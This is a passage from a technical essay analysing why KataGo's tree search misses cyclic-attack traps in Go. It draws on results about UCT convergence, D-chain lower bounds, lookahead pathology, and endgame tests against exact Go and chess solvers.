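Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, derived a corresponding formula for the opposite case, in which the search has underrated a winning move. They also measured how long early misjudgements delay the search in artificial game trees 20 moves deep, with two choices per turn. One move at the root won by force. The other lost by force, but most of the positions below it looked better on average. When the opponent's winning reply to the bad move was shallow and the first samples were misleading,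 the search took 148 passes to settle on the winning move. When the reply was deep, it took 3,800. Even with favourable first samples, the deeper reply raised the number of passes from 36 to 560. The cyclic attack poses a similar problem, with an attractive move whose refutation lies several moves away.

### How the cost grows with distance

Suppose the network misjudges every position until $d$ moves ahead, and the search considers $b$ moves at each turn. The search then has $b^d$ lines to examine.

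| Moves considered per turn | Truth 3 moves ahead | 6 moves ahead | 8 moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 729 | 6,561 |
| 5 | 125 | 15,625 | 390,625 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The last two columns roughly match the average gaps of 6.4 and 8.4 moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture. Two extra moves multiply the number of lines by $b^2$, which is 9 in the top row and 100 in the bottom row.

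A well-directed search can do better than the table. The attacker needs only one good move at each turn, so the search must check all the defender's replies but only one attacking move against each. That reduces the number of lines to about $b^{d/2}$. In Ramanujan and colleagues' trees with two choices per turn, the time to find a winning plan grew by a factor of about 1.5 for each extra move of depth, compared with 1.4 for an ideal search and 2 for one that examines every line.

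KataGo does much worse on the cyclic traps than the figures in the table. Six of the traps are 3 moves deep, so a search that considered ten moves per turn would examine 1,000 lines. Yet KataGo solved none of the six with 5,000 visits, and one took more than a million visits. A 3-move search would have to consider about 37 moves per turn to reach 50,000 lines, and about 136, a large share of the points on the board, to reach 2.5 million.

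A likely reason is that low priors hinder the search at several steps of the line. The adversary has to fill the ring's liberties to capture it. A network that evaluates the ring as safe will probably give those moves low priors, because they would be wasted if the ring were safe. KataGo uses the same network to predict the adversary's replies, so its search rarely explores the moves that would reveal the danger.

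As an example with invented numbers, suppose the adversary must fill two liberties, each with a move that has a prior of 0.01, while an alternative move has a prior of 0.9. Under KataGo's rule, the second filling move gets its first visit only after the position before it has had about 500 visits, so the first filling move also needs about 500. If the first move looks worse for the adversary than the alternative by 0.02, getting those visits takes about 900,000 visits to the position where the sequence begins. Reaching two unlikely moves can therefore take far more visits than the 10,000 lines in a search that considers 100 moves at each turn.

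Search can also fail when there are few lines to read, as in a common Go tactic called a ladder. One side has only one way to keep running and the other has only one way to keep chasing, so the stones zigzag across the board, often for dozens of moves. Because there is almost no branching, a search that followed the ladder to its end would need only dozens of visits. Wang and colleagues report that Go programs still misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids most of these mistakes because a separate hand-written routine reads ladders and passes the result to the network.

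*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) found the same difficulty in chess, before neural networks guided this kind of search. It tested UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo tree search with no policy prior, on traps, which are moves after which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. UCT detected traps that closed in 3 moves, but it did not reliably detect traps of 5 or 7 moves, even when it examined ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search would need. In one position with a 5-move trap, UCT valued the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, although the losing move's correct value was −1.

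UCT had looked far enough ahead. In the position with a 5-move trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time at depths beyond 5 moves, and with a 7-move trap it spent nearly 95% beyond 7. It searched deep into lines that looked promising and missed the shorter line containing the trap. Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps very unlikely in Go, because the result depends on territory across the whole board and a game rarely ends abruptly. The cyclic attack overcomes this by making one group so large that its capture decides the game.

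### Why delay helps the attacker

Chess programmers have long known a related problem, the horizon effect. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, traced it to the interaction between a program's evaluation of a position and its rules for ending the search. A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead does not detect a loss just beyond that limit. It may therefore play moves that only postpone the loss, evaluating them as if they prevented it.

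Lecture notes from a game programming course, UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, give an example. A chess program that searches seven moves deep has a knight trapped in a corner, and the opponent can capture it within those seven moves. By sacrificing a pawn elsewhere, the program delays the capture until just after its search ends. The search then shows the loss of only a pawn, so the sacrifice looks good, but the program will probably lose both pieces. Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, likewise describes delaying moves that hide an inevitable loss beyond the program's maximum search depth.

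KataGo has no fixed depth limit. It searches further ahead in lines that its network favours than in lines that it dismisses. If the search considers $b$ moves per turn, $N$ visits reach roughly $\log N / \log b$ moves ahead. Ten times as many visits add about two moves when $b$ is 3 and one move when $b$ is 10. If an attacker can postpone the capture by two moves, the defender needs 9 to 100 times as many visits for these values of $b$.

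The delay does the attacker little harm once KataGo can no longer save its ring. The ring may still have several liberties, but no defence works, and the adversary can fill the liberties whenever it chooses. In one of Pelrine's games against the KataGo bot on the public server, the bot's ring was beyond rescue by move 189 and, according to the game record, was captured at move 237. The delay does carry some risk, since the adversary's surrounding stones have to survive until the capture is complete.

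Wang and colleagues' account of the adversary's training fits this explanation. Successful attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need at least 3 moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. For nearly the first 500 million training steps, the adversary often built traps that closed sooner, and it struggled against opponents that searched. It began to beat them consistently as its traps took longer to close. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they inferred it from a sample of games and did not vary the delay alone.

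KataGo can itself delay the capture further. In one of the ten positions that Wang and colleagues tested with longer searches, it chose an inconclusive move, a threat, at every setting from 50,000 to 500,000 visits. The threat and the opponent's answer push the capture two moves further away. This looks like the horizon effect, although KataGo can also make a threat as a harmless exchange before defending.

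### What KataGo's win estimates reveal

The two explanations predict different patterns in KataGo's win estimate during a lost game. If the search only overlooked saving moves and judged the resulting positions correctly, the estimate would fall soon after the last chance had passed. If the network misjudges every position that contains the ring, the estimate should stay high until the capture is close and then collapse.

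The games fit the second prediction. KataGo often puts its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture, but its last chance to prevent the capture comes 6 to 8 moves before it on average. KataGo therefore rates a lost position as almost certainly won for several moves. Low priors on the saving moves cannot explain this, because there are no saving moves after the last chance. Low priors on the adversary's capturing moves may contribute, because they make the search less likely to explore the line that would correct the estimate.

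One game against KataGo at 1,600 visits shows how long the misjudgement can last. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. On move 20 the adversary began to build a small group that looked dead, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded the KataGo stones that had formed a ring around that group. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. After that KataGo could not recover, and the game continued for another 109 moves.

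Wang and colleagues also measured KataGo's prediction error throughout whole games, with 4,096 visits per move. They used cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ when the engine gives probability $p$ to the actual result. A 99% estimate scores 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. In games the adversary won, KataGo's average error stayed well above its level in ordinary self-play for most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves from the end. Play can continue long after the ring is captured, so this timing is consistent with KataGo's win estimate collapsing shortly before the capture.

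In some games the estimate swings up and down before it settles. Wang and colleagues show a randomly selected game in which the estimate changed suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. A ko is a position in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. Before recapturing, a player makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Each threat and answer delays the outcome by two moves, so the capture of the ring could repeatedly move beyond KataGo's horizon and back within it.

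The adversary's estimates in these games are evidence against another possibility, that KataGo's real chances were changing, as they can when a single threat decides a ko fight. The adversary's network had trained on such positions, and its estimates for the same boards changed much more slowly and were less confident than KataGo's.

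## Does theory promise that enough search would fix the error?

In a sense it does. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, the search method that later missed the chess traps described above, and argued that it finds the best move if it runs long enough. That conclusion does not depend on how well an engine judges rings of stones. But the search can need more visits than any computer will ever perform, and researchers have proved that it does for some simple puzzles.

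### What the guarantee says

UCT treats each position in the tree as a row of slot machines, one for each legal move, whose average payouts are unknown. A gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that may turn out to be better. At a position with $N$ visits, UCT picks the child $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(c)}}$$

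where $C$ is a constant. The second term does the same job as the exploration term in KataGo's rule. It has no policy prior, and it grows with the logarithm of the visits instead of their square root. A neglected move's score keeps rising, however slowly, so UCT never abandons a move for good.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. One move before the end, the payouts are real results, so their averages settle on the value of the best move. One move earlier, the payouts drift at first and then settle, so the same argument applies, and so on up to the root. Kocsis and Szepesvári considered games of at most $D$ moves, scaled the results to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplied the exploration term by $D$. They concluded that the error in the root's value shrinks roughly as $(\ln n)/n$ with the number of visits $n$, and that the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero.

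Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in this proof. One step requires a series of random quantities to be independent, but they are not, because each choice in the search depends on earlier results. UCT's logarithmic term also requires large deviations from the average to be exponentially rare, which they generally are not, even for a single row of slot machines. Shah and colleagues replaced the term with one proportional to $N^{1/4}/N(c)^{1/2}$ and proved that this version converges. AlphaGo Zero's term, which has the same form as KataGo's, grows as $N^{1/2}/N(c)$. Shah and colleagues call it qualitatively similar to theirs, but their proof does not cover it. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later work has extended the repaired result to problems with chance events, which Go does not have.

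The repaired theorem also describes a search that stops at a fixed depth and relies on estimates there, much as an engine relies on its network. If those estimates are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_0$, the error at the root after $n$ visits is at most

$$\delta\,\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}), \qquad \delta < 1$$

More search removes the error that comes from searching too little, but not the error in the network's judgments at the bottom of the tree. In the setting Shah and colleagues analyze, later rewards count for less, so an error at the bottom shrinks on its way up. The result of a Go game counts the same whether the game ends on move 100 or move 300, so nothing would shrink the error. If the network misjudged every position at that depth in the same way, unlimited search would converge on the network's mistake.

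The guarantee still holds in principle for KataGo because its search tree has no fixed depth. Its exploration term grows without limit for any move whose prior is above zero. With unlimited visits and rules that forbid endless repetition, the search would eventually follow every line to the end of the game. Each network estimate enters the averages once, while a finished game adds its true result every time the search returns to it, so the true results would eventually outweigh the estimates.

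### Why a limit says little about a real budget

A statement about a limit is compatible with any behaviour before it. A search could choose the losing move for its first $10^{100}$ visits and still converge. To learn anything about a real engine, we need to know how fast the probability of error falls, and the bound that Kocsis and Szepesvári give is

$$P(\text{wrong move}) \le K\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{36}\right)^2}$$

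Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the best move and the next best, and $K$ and $\rho$ are positive constants that the theorem does not specify. In the easiest case, the best move wins and every other move loses, so $\Delta = 1$. If $\rho$ is also 1, the exponent is 1/2,592, and halving the bound takes $2^{2592}$ times as many visits, or about $10^{780}$. If $\rho$ were 10, it would still take about $10^{78}$ times as many.

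Real searches do far better than this bound, as Kocsis and Szepesvári's own experiments show. To model games such as Go, where a final count decides the result, they generated random game trees in which each move has a hidden value and the sum of the values decides the winner. UCT found the right move after roughly $b^{D/2}$ visits, where $b$ is the number of moves per turn. This is the square root of the number of complete lines of play. UCT did about as well as alpha-beta search, the classic method of chess programs.

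These trees suit an averaging search, because two lines that share most of their moves have similar sums. They are also small, with at most 20 moves in a line. For a Go position with 100 moves left to play and 100 legal moves at each turn, the square root of the number of lines is $10^{100}$. The experiments explain why UCT works well on problems of moderate size, but they give no reason to expect that it could search a game of Go to its end.

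### A puzzle that keeps the search waiting

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduces a puzzle, now known as the D-chain, that UCT takes extremely long to solve. It has one player and no chance events. At each step the player either continues along a chain or leaves it. Leaving after $d$ steps pays $1-(d+1)/D$, and continuing for all $D$ steps pays 1. When $D$ is 10, leaving immediately pays 0.9, leaving after one step pays 0.8, and so on down to 0 after nine steps, but taking the tenth step pays 1.

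The search tries leaving first and finds a reward of 0.9. When it explores the chain, it finds rewards of 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.6, and each one makes continuing look worse. At every step, continuing looks worse than leaving by at least $1/D$ until the search has reached the end once.

The search therefore continues only when the exploration term makes up that difference. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, worked this out for the search rule of AlphaGo and its successors, assuming that the policy prior gives both choices the same probability. Let $m_d$ be the number of visits to the position $d$ steps along the chain, and let $c$ be the PUCT constant times the prior of one half. Before the search can reach the full reward, every position on the chain must satisfy

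$$c\,\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d+1} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2$$

Each step back towards the root squares the required number of visits, apart from the division by $cD$. Squaring a number doubles its exponent, so repeated squaring gives a double-exponential number, meaning one of the form $2^{2^D}$, with a somewhat smaller $D$ to allow for the divisions.

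In a chain with $D = 16$ and $c = 1$, the growth begins suddenly. Near the end of the chain, the division by 16 cancels the squaring, so the minimum number of visits only doubles at each step, from 2 at the last position before the full reward to 1,024 six steps from the root. It then rises to 4,096, 65,536, 17 million, $10^{12}$, $5\times10^{21}$ and, at the root, $9\times10^{40}$. Checking every position to the same depth would take about 131,000 visits.

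Coquelin and Munos mishandled the repeated division in their proof. The division compounds at every squaring and can cancel the growth if the visit counts start too low. Orseau and Munos repaired the proof by starting the squaring further up the chain, where doubling alone has already produced enough visits. With a chain of 20 steps and $c = 2$, their bound for AlphaGo's rule exceeds $10^{200}$ visits. UCT's logarithmic term grows more slowly, and its bound is even larger. At 16 steps it is $e^{e^{25}}$ visits, a number with about 31 billion digits.

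Orseau and Munos point out a loophole in the proof. If leaving the chain ends the puzzle, a search could mark each finished position and never visit it again. It would then run out of exits and reach the full reward after about $D$ attempts. Letting each exit lead into an endless tree closes the loophole. Go resembles this second version because the misleading values in a cyclic attack come from unfinished positions with enormous trees below them, so skipping finished games would save KataGo very little search.

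The equal priors are a bigger difference from Go. A trained network that favours the right path can lead the search down a long chain in a few visits, and one that disfavours it makes the wait longer than Orseau and Munos's figures. The cyclic attack probably creates the second situation, because of the low priors on the adversary's liberty-filling moves. The earlier example of two unlikely filling moves, which took about 900,000 visits to explore, was a chain of this kind with two links. A third filling move, again with a prior of 0.01 and an apparent loss of 0.02, would raise the total to

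$$\left(\frac{900{,}000 \times 0.02}{1.1 \times 0.01}\right)^2 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{12}$$

This assumes that KataGo's replies between the filling moves require no extra visits. The attack in Go may need only a few filling moves, so the D-chain's enormous numbers do not apply there. But the squaring still does, and a few squarings are enough to exhaust any realistic visit budget.

Nguyen and Ramanujan object to applying such puzzles to two-player games. A winning strategy has to answer every reply by the opponent, so a won position has exponentially many winning endings, not a single one hidden among losing ones. In the cyclic attack, the adversary does have a winning ending for every way KataGo might reply, but the attack is still hard to read because nearly all of those endings come after the same few filling moves.

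### Safer searches and what they cost

Coquelin and Munos also proposed searches with better worst cases. One multiplies the exploration term by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of moves still to come, so the search explores much more widely near the root. Its worst case grows only exponentially with depth. But it divides its visits almost equally between the moves at the root for an exponentially long time, even if one move leads only to wins and the other only to losses. A second method, Flat-UCB, treats every possible ending as a separate option to sample and passes the highest score up the tree instead of an average. Its worst case is proportional to the number of endings, and Go has too many for the method to be practical.

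A more recent method does not use averaging. Levin tree search visits positions in order of their depth divided by the probability that a policy assigns to the path leading there, so it reaches every position within a predictable time. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) run such a search from every position visited, including the root, and divide the effort among them according to weights. On the D-chain they use the rewards as the weights. These weights, including 1 for the root, total at most $(D+1)/2$, and a single Levin search from the root would find the full reward within $2^{D+1}-1$ visits. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of $(D+1)2^D$ visits for the combined search.

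The table compares this limit with the minimum for AlphaGo's rule and with a search that checks every position level by level. The minimum for AlphaGo's rule comes from Orseau and Munos's inequality with $c = 1$.

| Chain length $D$ | Every position, level by level | Rerooted Levin search, at most | AlphaGo's rule, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 11,264 | 4,300 |
| 12 | 8,191 | 53,248 | 3.7 million |
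| 14 | 32,767 | 245,760 | $4 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 16 | 131,071 | 1.1 million | $9 \times 10^{40}$ |

A single deceptive reward can also mislead the search. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree in which one of the first two moves pays a reward $\alpha$ at once and the full reward lies $d$ moves deep behind the other. With equal priors and a PUCT constant of 2, an AlphaZero-style search needs at least $(\alpha 2^{d-1})^2$ visits to find the full reward. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $d$ is 20, that is about 220 billion visits, whereas checking every position would take 2 million. This tree is nearer to KataGo's situation than the D-chain is, because one attractive move is enough to keep the search away from a better one.

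The comparison with rerooted Levin search shows that the D-chain's extreme delays come from the way UCT and its relatives explore, and that lookahead need not be so slow on such problems. It does not show that rerooted Levin search would be a better engine for Go. Orseau and colleagues warn that their examples do not show it to be better in general, least of all against an opponent. Their theorem limits the time needed to reach one particular position, such as the solution to a puzzle. In Go, reaching a position in which the ring dies would only reveal the danger, and KataGo would still have to check whether a different reply saves the ring.

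### Traps in a real game

The chess traps described earlier show the same weakness in positions from real play. Ramanujan and colleagues call a trap level $k$ if exposing it takes a full search of $k+1$ moves. In the 200 grandmaster games they examined, roughly 12% of the positions after 47 moves, counting both players' moves, had a trap at level 5 or below.

Given unlimited time, UCT converges to the right answer in all of these positions. In practice, it still missed some of the deeper traps after searching 50 times as many positions as a full search would need. With a level-7 trap, some runs found the forced loss after about five times the effort of a full search, and others never found it. Convergence in the limit therefore doesn't ensure that UCT will find a refutation in practice, even one only five to seven moves long.

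Of the theoretical and artificial cases, the chess traps are the most similar to those in the cyclic attack, which are about as deep. With a good policy, which UCT lacks, search would find many of the chess traps quickly. In positions with a ring, KataGo's policy probably makes search slower to find the trap.

Chess programs avoid shallow traps by searching every line to a modest depth, but Go has too many moves for that. With 200 legal moves per turn, a full search nine moves deep has about $5\times10^{20}$ lines. Perfect pruning would reduce this to its square root, roughly 20 billion, which is still 2,000 times the largest search budget KataGo used in whole games against the adversary. A search that stopped a move or two before the capture would also depend on the network's wrong evaluation of the ring.

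### Can more search make the choice worse?

So far, more search has been slow to help but has not done harm. It can do harm, an effect known as lookahead pathology, in the artificial games that Nguyen and Ramanujan designed, which they call critical win-loss games. Every position in these games is a win for one player or the other.

They build each game tree from the starting position down. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves them losing. If the player to move is winning, one move chosen at random keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate, $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0, every move by a winning player keeps the win, and when $\gamma$ is 1, only one move does.

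A high critical rate causes trouble because wins and losses mix quickly further down the tree. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and there are two moves per turn, one winning and one losing. The next table shows the expected share of positions below each move that are truly won for the player choosing the move.

| Moves ahead | Below the winning move | Below the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
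| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 points |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.8 points |

Each extra move of lookahead multiplies the difference by $k = 1-\gamma+\gamma/b$, where $b$ is the number of moves per turn. Here each step halves the difference, and with ten moves per turn each step would cut it to a tenth. A search that spreads its visits evenly soon has most of them at depths where the two moves look the same. Its averages then contain almost no information about which move wins, even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

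Nguyen and Ramanujan's main theorem makes this precise for a critical rate of 1. It states that UCT with a budget of $N$ visits becomes pathological if its exploration constant is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

For 10,000 visits, the constant is about 233,000 when position values lie between 0 and 1. A constant that large outweighs the values and forces the search to fill the tree level by level. KataGo's constant is 1.1, in a somewhat different formula. On its own, the theorem would have little practical relevance, since nobody would run an engine with such a large constant.

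The experiments are harder to dismiss because the effect often appeared at much smaller constants. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, each 50 moves long, for every combination of settings and compared UCT's accuracy at 10 visits with its accuracy at up to 100,000. At a critical rate of 1, extra search reduced accuracy regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves available per turn or the method of evaluation. At 0.9 the effect was clearest with many available moves and strong exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search, which takes the best value instead of an average, had the same problem at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

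About 40–50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. Yet deeper search has made chess programs much stronger, and earlier research found pathology only in certain parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a board game played with seeds. Chess also has many positions with rates near 0, while the artificial games keep the same rate throughout, so a high rate at one point in a game is evidently not enough to cause pathology.

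The cyclic attack probably lacks the mixing that drives the effect. At KataGo's last chance to save the ring, few moves may work, so the critical rate there could be high. But once the ring can't be saved, the adversary can usually fill the liberties when it likes, and few of its moves throw the win away. Most positions after KataGo's mistake are then truly lost, so the difference between a saving move and the mistake remains many moves later. Nguyen and Ramanujan also drew each position's evaluation separately from realistic distributions, so the evaluation errors were independent, unlike KataGo's. This reading fits the position tests, in which KataGo's choices improved with more search.

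The pathology results are a reason not to make KataGo explore more. Coquelin and Munos recommend more exploration when a search neglects good moves, and a larger exploration constant would bring KataGo to the liberty-filling moves sooner. But it would also leave fewer visits for reading promising lines deeply, and Nguyen and Ramanujan warn that too much exploration can create problems of its own. The right setting depends on the critical rates in Go, which they did not measure. They estimated the rates for chess by treating the results of a deep search by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, as correct. The same method would fail with KataGo on ring positions, where a search of a billion visits can still return the wrong answer.

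## Does more search help when the right move is known?

Late in a game of Go, the board often splits into small areas that no longer affect each other, and a program can then work out the best move exactly, without relying on KataGo's own evaluation. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such positions to compare KataGo with perfect play. A little search helped, but on the hardest puzzles KataGo's stronger network got worse again at the largest search budgets. In similar tests on chess endgames, search removed nearly all of an engine's mistakes.

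### Puzzles with an exact answer

The puzzles come from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. In each of its 22 problems, White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. Most of the board is settled, and the result depends on the order in which the players play in the few remaining areas. Strong humans find this hard too. In *Analyzing KataGo*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Husna (2024) recounts that Berlekamp set up such a position, beat a Japanese champion from it, then swapped colours and won again.

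An ordinary search has to consider moves in all the areas at once. Suppose there are six areas, each with four points that the players fill in a fixed order. Those 24 moves can follow one another in about $3\times10^{15}$ different orders. The exact solver avoids this by finding the stones and territories that are certainly safe, splitting off the areas between them, and searching each area separately. It gives a local position $p$ the value

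$$C(p) = \{\,C(b_1),\dots,C(b_n) \mid C(w_1),\dots,C(w_m)\,\}$$

where the $b_i$ are the positions Black can reach with one move there and the $w_j$ are those White can reach. From these values it computes each move's incentive, which measures how much the move improves the position for the player who makes it. A move whose incentive beats all the others is optimal, and the solver can play it without looking further. If no move stands out, it searches the leading candidates on the whole board. It can handle puzzles whose solutions run to more than 60 moves.

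Husna and Müller also used three test sets derived from the 22 originals. The modified problems, which come from Müller's 1999 paper on the solver's method, keep the same endgame values but add safe stones between the areas so the solver can separate them. The "perfect games" are 126 positions that arise when the solver plays nine of the modified problems to the end. The last set has 371 positions from versions of problem C.11 simplified by turning some of its 29 areas into settled territory.

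The experiment used KataGo with two networks. The strong network has 18 blocks of layers, and the weak one has 6, with fewer channels in each block and much less training. A move counted as correct if the solver rated it optimal. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Test set | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
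| Original | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| C.11 subsets | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The scores in the bottom two rows are less impressive than they look because those positions often have four to ten winning moves, while most of the original and modified problems have only one or two. The positions in the bottom two rows also get simpler as the solver plays them out.

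Some of the strong network's errors without search were large. In modified C.4, only one move wins, and the network gave a losing move a probability 34 percentage points higher than the winning move. The network seems biased toward captures, and often ranks a simple capture above a quieter move worth slightly more.

### Ten doublings of the search

Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily on the original and modified problems but reached only about 60%, roughly what the strong network had scored on them without search.

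The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. This surprised Husna and Müller, who suggest that KataGo finds a correct move partly by chance in several of the puzzles. The set of 22 puzzles is small enough for chance to matter. Each puzzle counts for 4.5 percentage points, so the gain from 58.2% to 73.6% is between three and four puzzles. Husna also reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. The decline is therefore weak evidence that deeper search does harm, but better evidence that search does not improve KataGo's results on these puzzles as steadily as it does in ordinary games. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), a talk on the same experiments, describes the improvements as small and inconsistent.

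Both networks missed the right move in one position from the C.11 subsets at every search budget. The weak network picked the same wrong move each time, while the strong one picked four different wrong ones. Black is to play and loses even with the right move, so the mistake only affects the margin. In a match from what appears to be this position, KataGo lost by 1.5 points when it could have lost by 0.5.

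Small error rates added up over a game in the matches. KataGo played White against the solver from positions where White can force a win. It won every match from the C.11 subsets and 109 of 120 (90.8%) from the perfect games. (The paper gives the search limit as 500 visits per move, but Husna's thesis reports the same result at 100.) If errors are independent, a player who finds a correct move 98.3% of the time and needs six in a row succeeds in about 90% of games. One of KataGo's losses came on a simple 9×9 board with long, narrow corridors of empty points, where several moves have nearly the same value.

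KataGo is worse at ranking moves by incentive than at finding one that wins. With the strong network and 100 visits, it chose an optimal move in 97.6% of the perfect-game positions that have a single best incentive, but it chose the move with that incentive in only 85%. In the C.11 subsets, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. This doesn't matter when several moves win, but when only one does, the search has to detect a difference that the network has barely learned.

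### Two puzzles, followed through the search

In the original problem C.3, White's only winning move is at K1. The strong network gives K1 a prior of 10% and three losing moves priors of 35%, 17% and 11%. J13 starts with a high prior, but its value drops as the search proceeds. The value of K1 rises and then falls. F11, which also loses, starts with a low prior and gradually becomes the favourite. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits go to F11, and KataGo has still not found K1 after 200,000.

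Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because a prior of 10% is far from tiny. According to Haque, Husna and colleagues, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays at about 30% to 34%, although White has a certain win. A gap of 4 percentage points is 0.08 on the scale from −1 to 1. With the constant from Wu's paper, a move with K1's prior that trails by that much would receive about

$$\frac{1.1 \times 0.10 \times \sqrt{200{,}000}}{0.08} \approx 600$$

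visits, and more if the gap were smaller. The search probably looked at several hundred positions after the winning move and found them about as bad as the positions after the losing ones. As with the rings, the network's values are wrong well beyond the first move. Here, though, KataGo takes a won position for a lost one.

In the modified version of C.11, the winning moves are G13, L4, P9 and Q17. The network gives them priors similar to those of the losing moves D11, F16 and C5, and the search at first visits the winning moves less often. After about 1,600 visits, the value of P9 improves markedly and KataGo starts to choose it. With still more search, the value of P9 falls and KataGo switches to C5, which loses the game.

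KataGo's other statistics suggest that its search never found the reason P9 was right. Its win estimates for the losing moves stay high throughout. D11 even has a higher win estimate than C5, but KataGo also weighs a broader measure of value and a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for how little the search has explored a move. C5 scores best on the broader measure, and the lower bounds of all the moves end up almost equal. When the candidates are this close, a slight drift in the averages can change the choice. The correct answer at 1,600 visits was probably luck, so losing it is a weaker sign of lookahead pathology than it first appears.

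### Chess endings, where search nearly closes the gap

Chess allows a much larger test. Researchers have computed the result, with perfect play, of every position with seven pieces or fewer, and stored these results in databases called endgame tablebases. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same design as AlphaZero. In nine types of ending with three or four pieces, they tested every distinct position where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

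The next table adds up the mistakes in the six four-piece endings, which cover about 20.6 million positions. The underlying counts are in Haque's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), which extends the paper. A simulation here is one visit at the root.

| Simulations per move | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 2,061,880 | 47,581 |
| 400 | 171,936 | 714 |
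| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

With the strong network, 1,600 simulations removed more than 99.8% of the mistakes. Training mattered even more, as the weak network still made more mistakes with 1,600 simulations than the strong one made with no search. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, found a similarly sharp drop in mistakes when they gave both engines a 400-position search on four sets of positions from three types of ending.

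Search helped less in a harder ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. Haque tested a 1% sample of these positions. The strong network erred in 1.86% of them without search and in 0.028% with 1,600 simulations. Search therefore cut the error rate by a factor of about 67, compared with more than 500 in the four-piece endings.

Search worked best when the decisive result was only a few moves away. In the chess endgame of queen against rook, a 400-simulation search corrected all the network's errors in positions with a short forced mate, no matter how bad the network's first choice was. The remaining mistakes were all in positions where mate was many moves away, although the error rate did not rise smoothly with the number of moves to mate.

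In a few positions, search replaced a correct first choice with a wrong one. In one, a pawn race, advancing a pawn to d4 wins and moving the king to b3 only draws. The network gives the pawn move a slightly higher prior, 35.6% against 34.8%, but gives the position after the king move a higher value, 0.146 against 0.105. Searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations choose the king move. At about 2,200 simulations, the search reaches positions where both sides have promoted a pawn to a queen, which the network evaluates as almost certain wins. The pawn move's average value then rises sharply, and from 2,700 simulations the engine plays it.

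In a more persistent case from the five-piece sample, the engine picks a winning rook move for the first 36 simulations, then prefers moves that only draw until it has run more than 80,000. After that it settles on a different winning move. Anyone who tested it only at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations would conclude that search had made the engine's choice worse.

The search errs and then recovers because the network's values are slightly wrong near the root but right a few moves later, where a deep enough search reaches them. In C.3, KataGo's estimates for the winning and losing moves were still almost the same after 200,000 visits. Haque and colleagues found that deep search eventually corrected the errors they tracked in four-piece endings, but in some chess positions the correction takes far longer.

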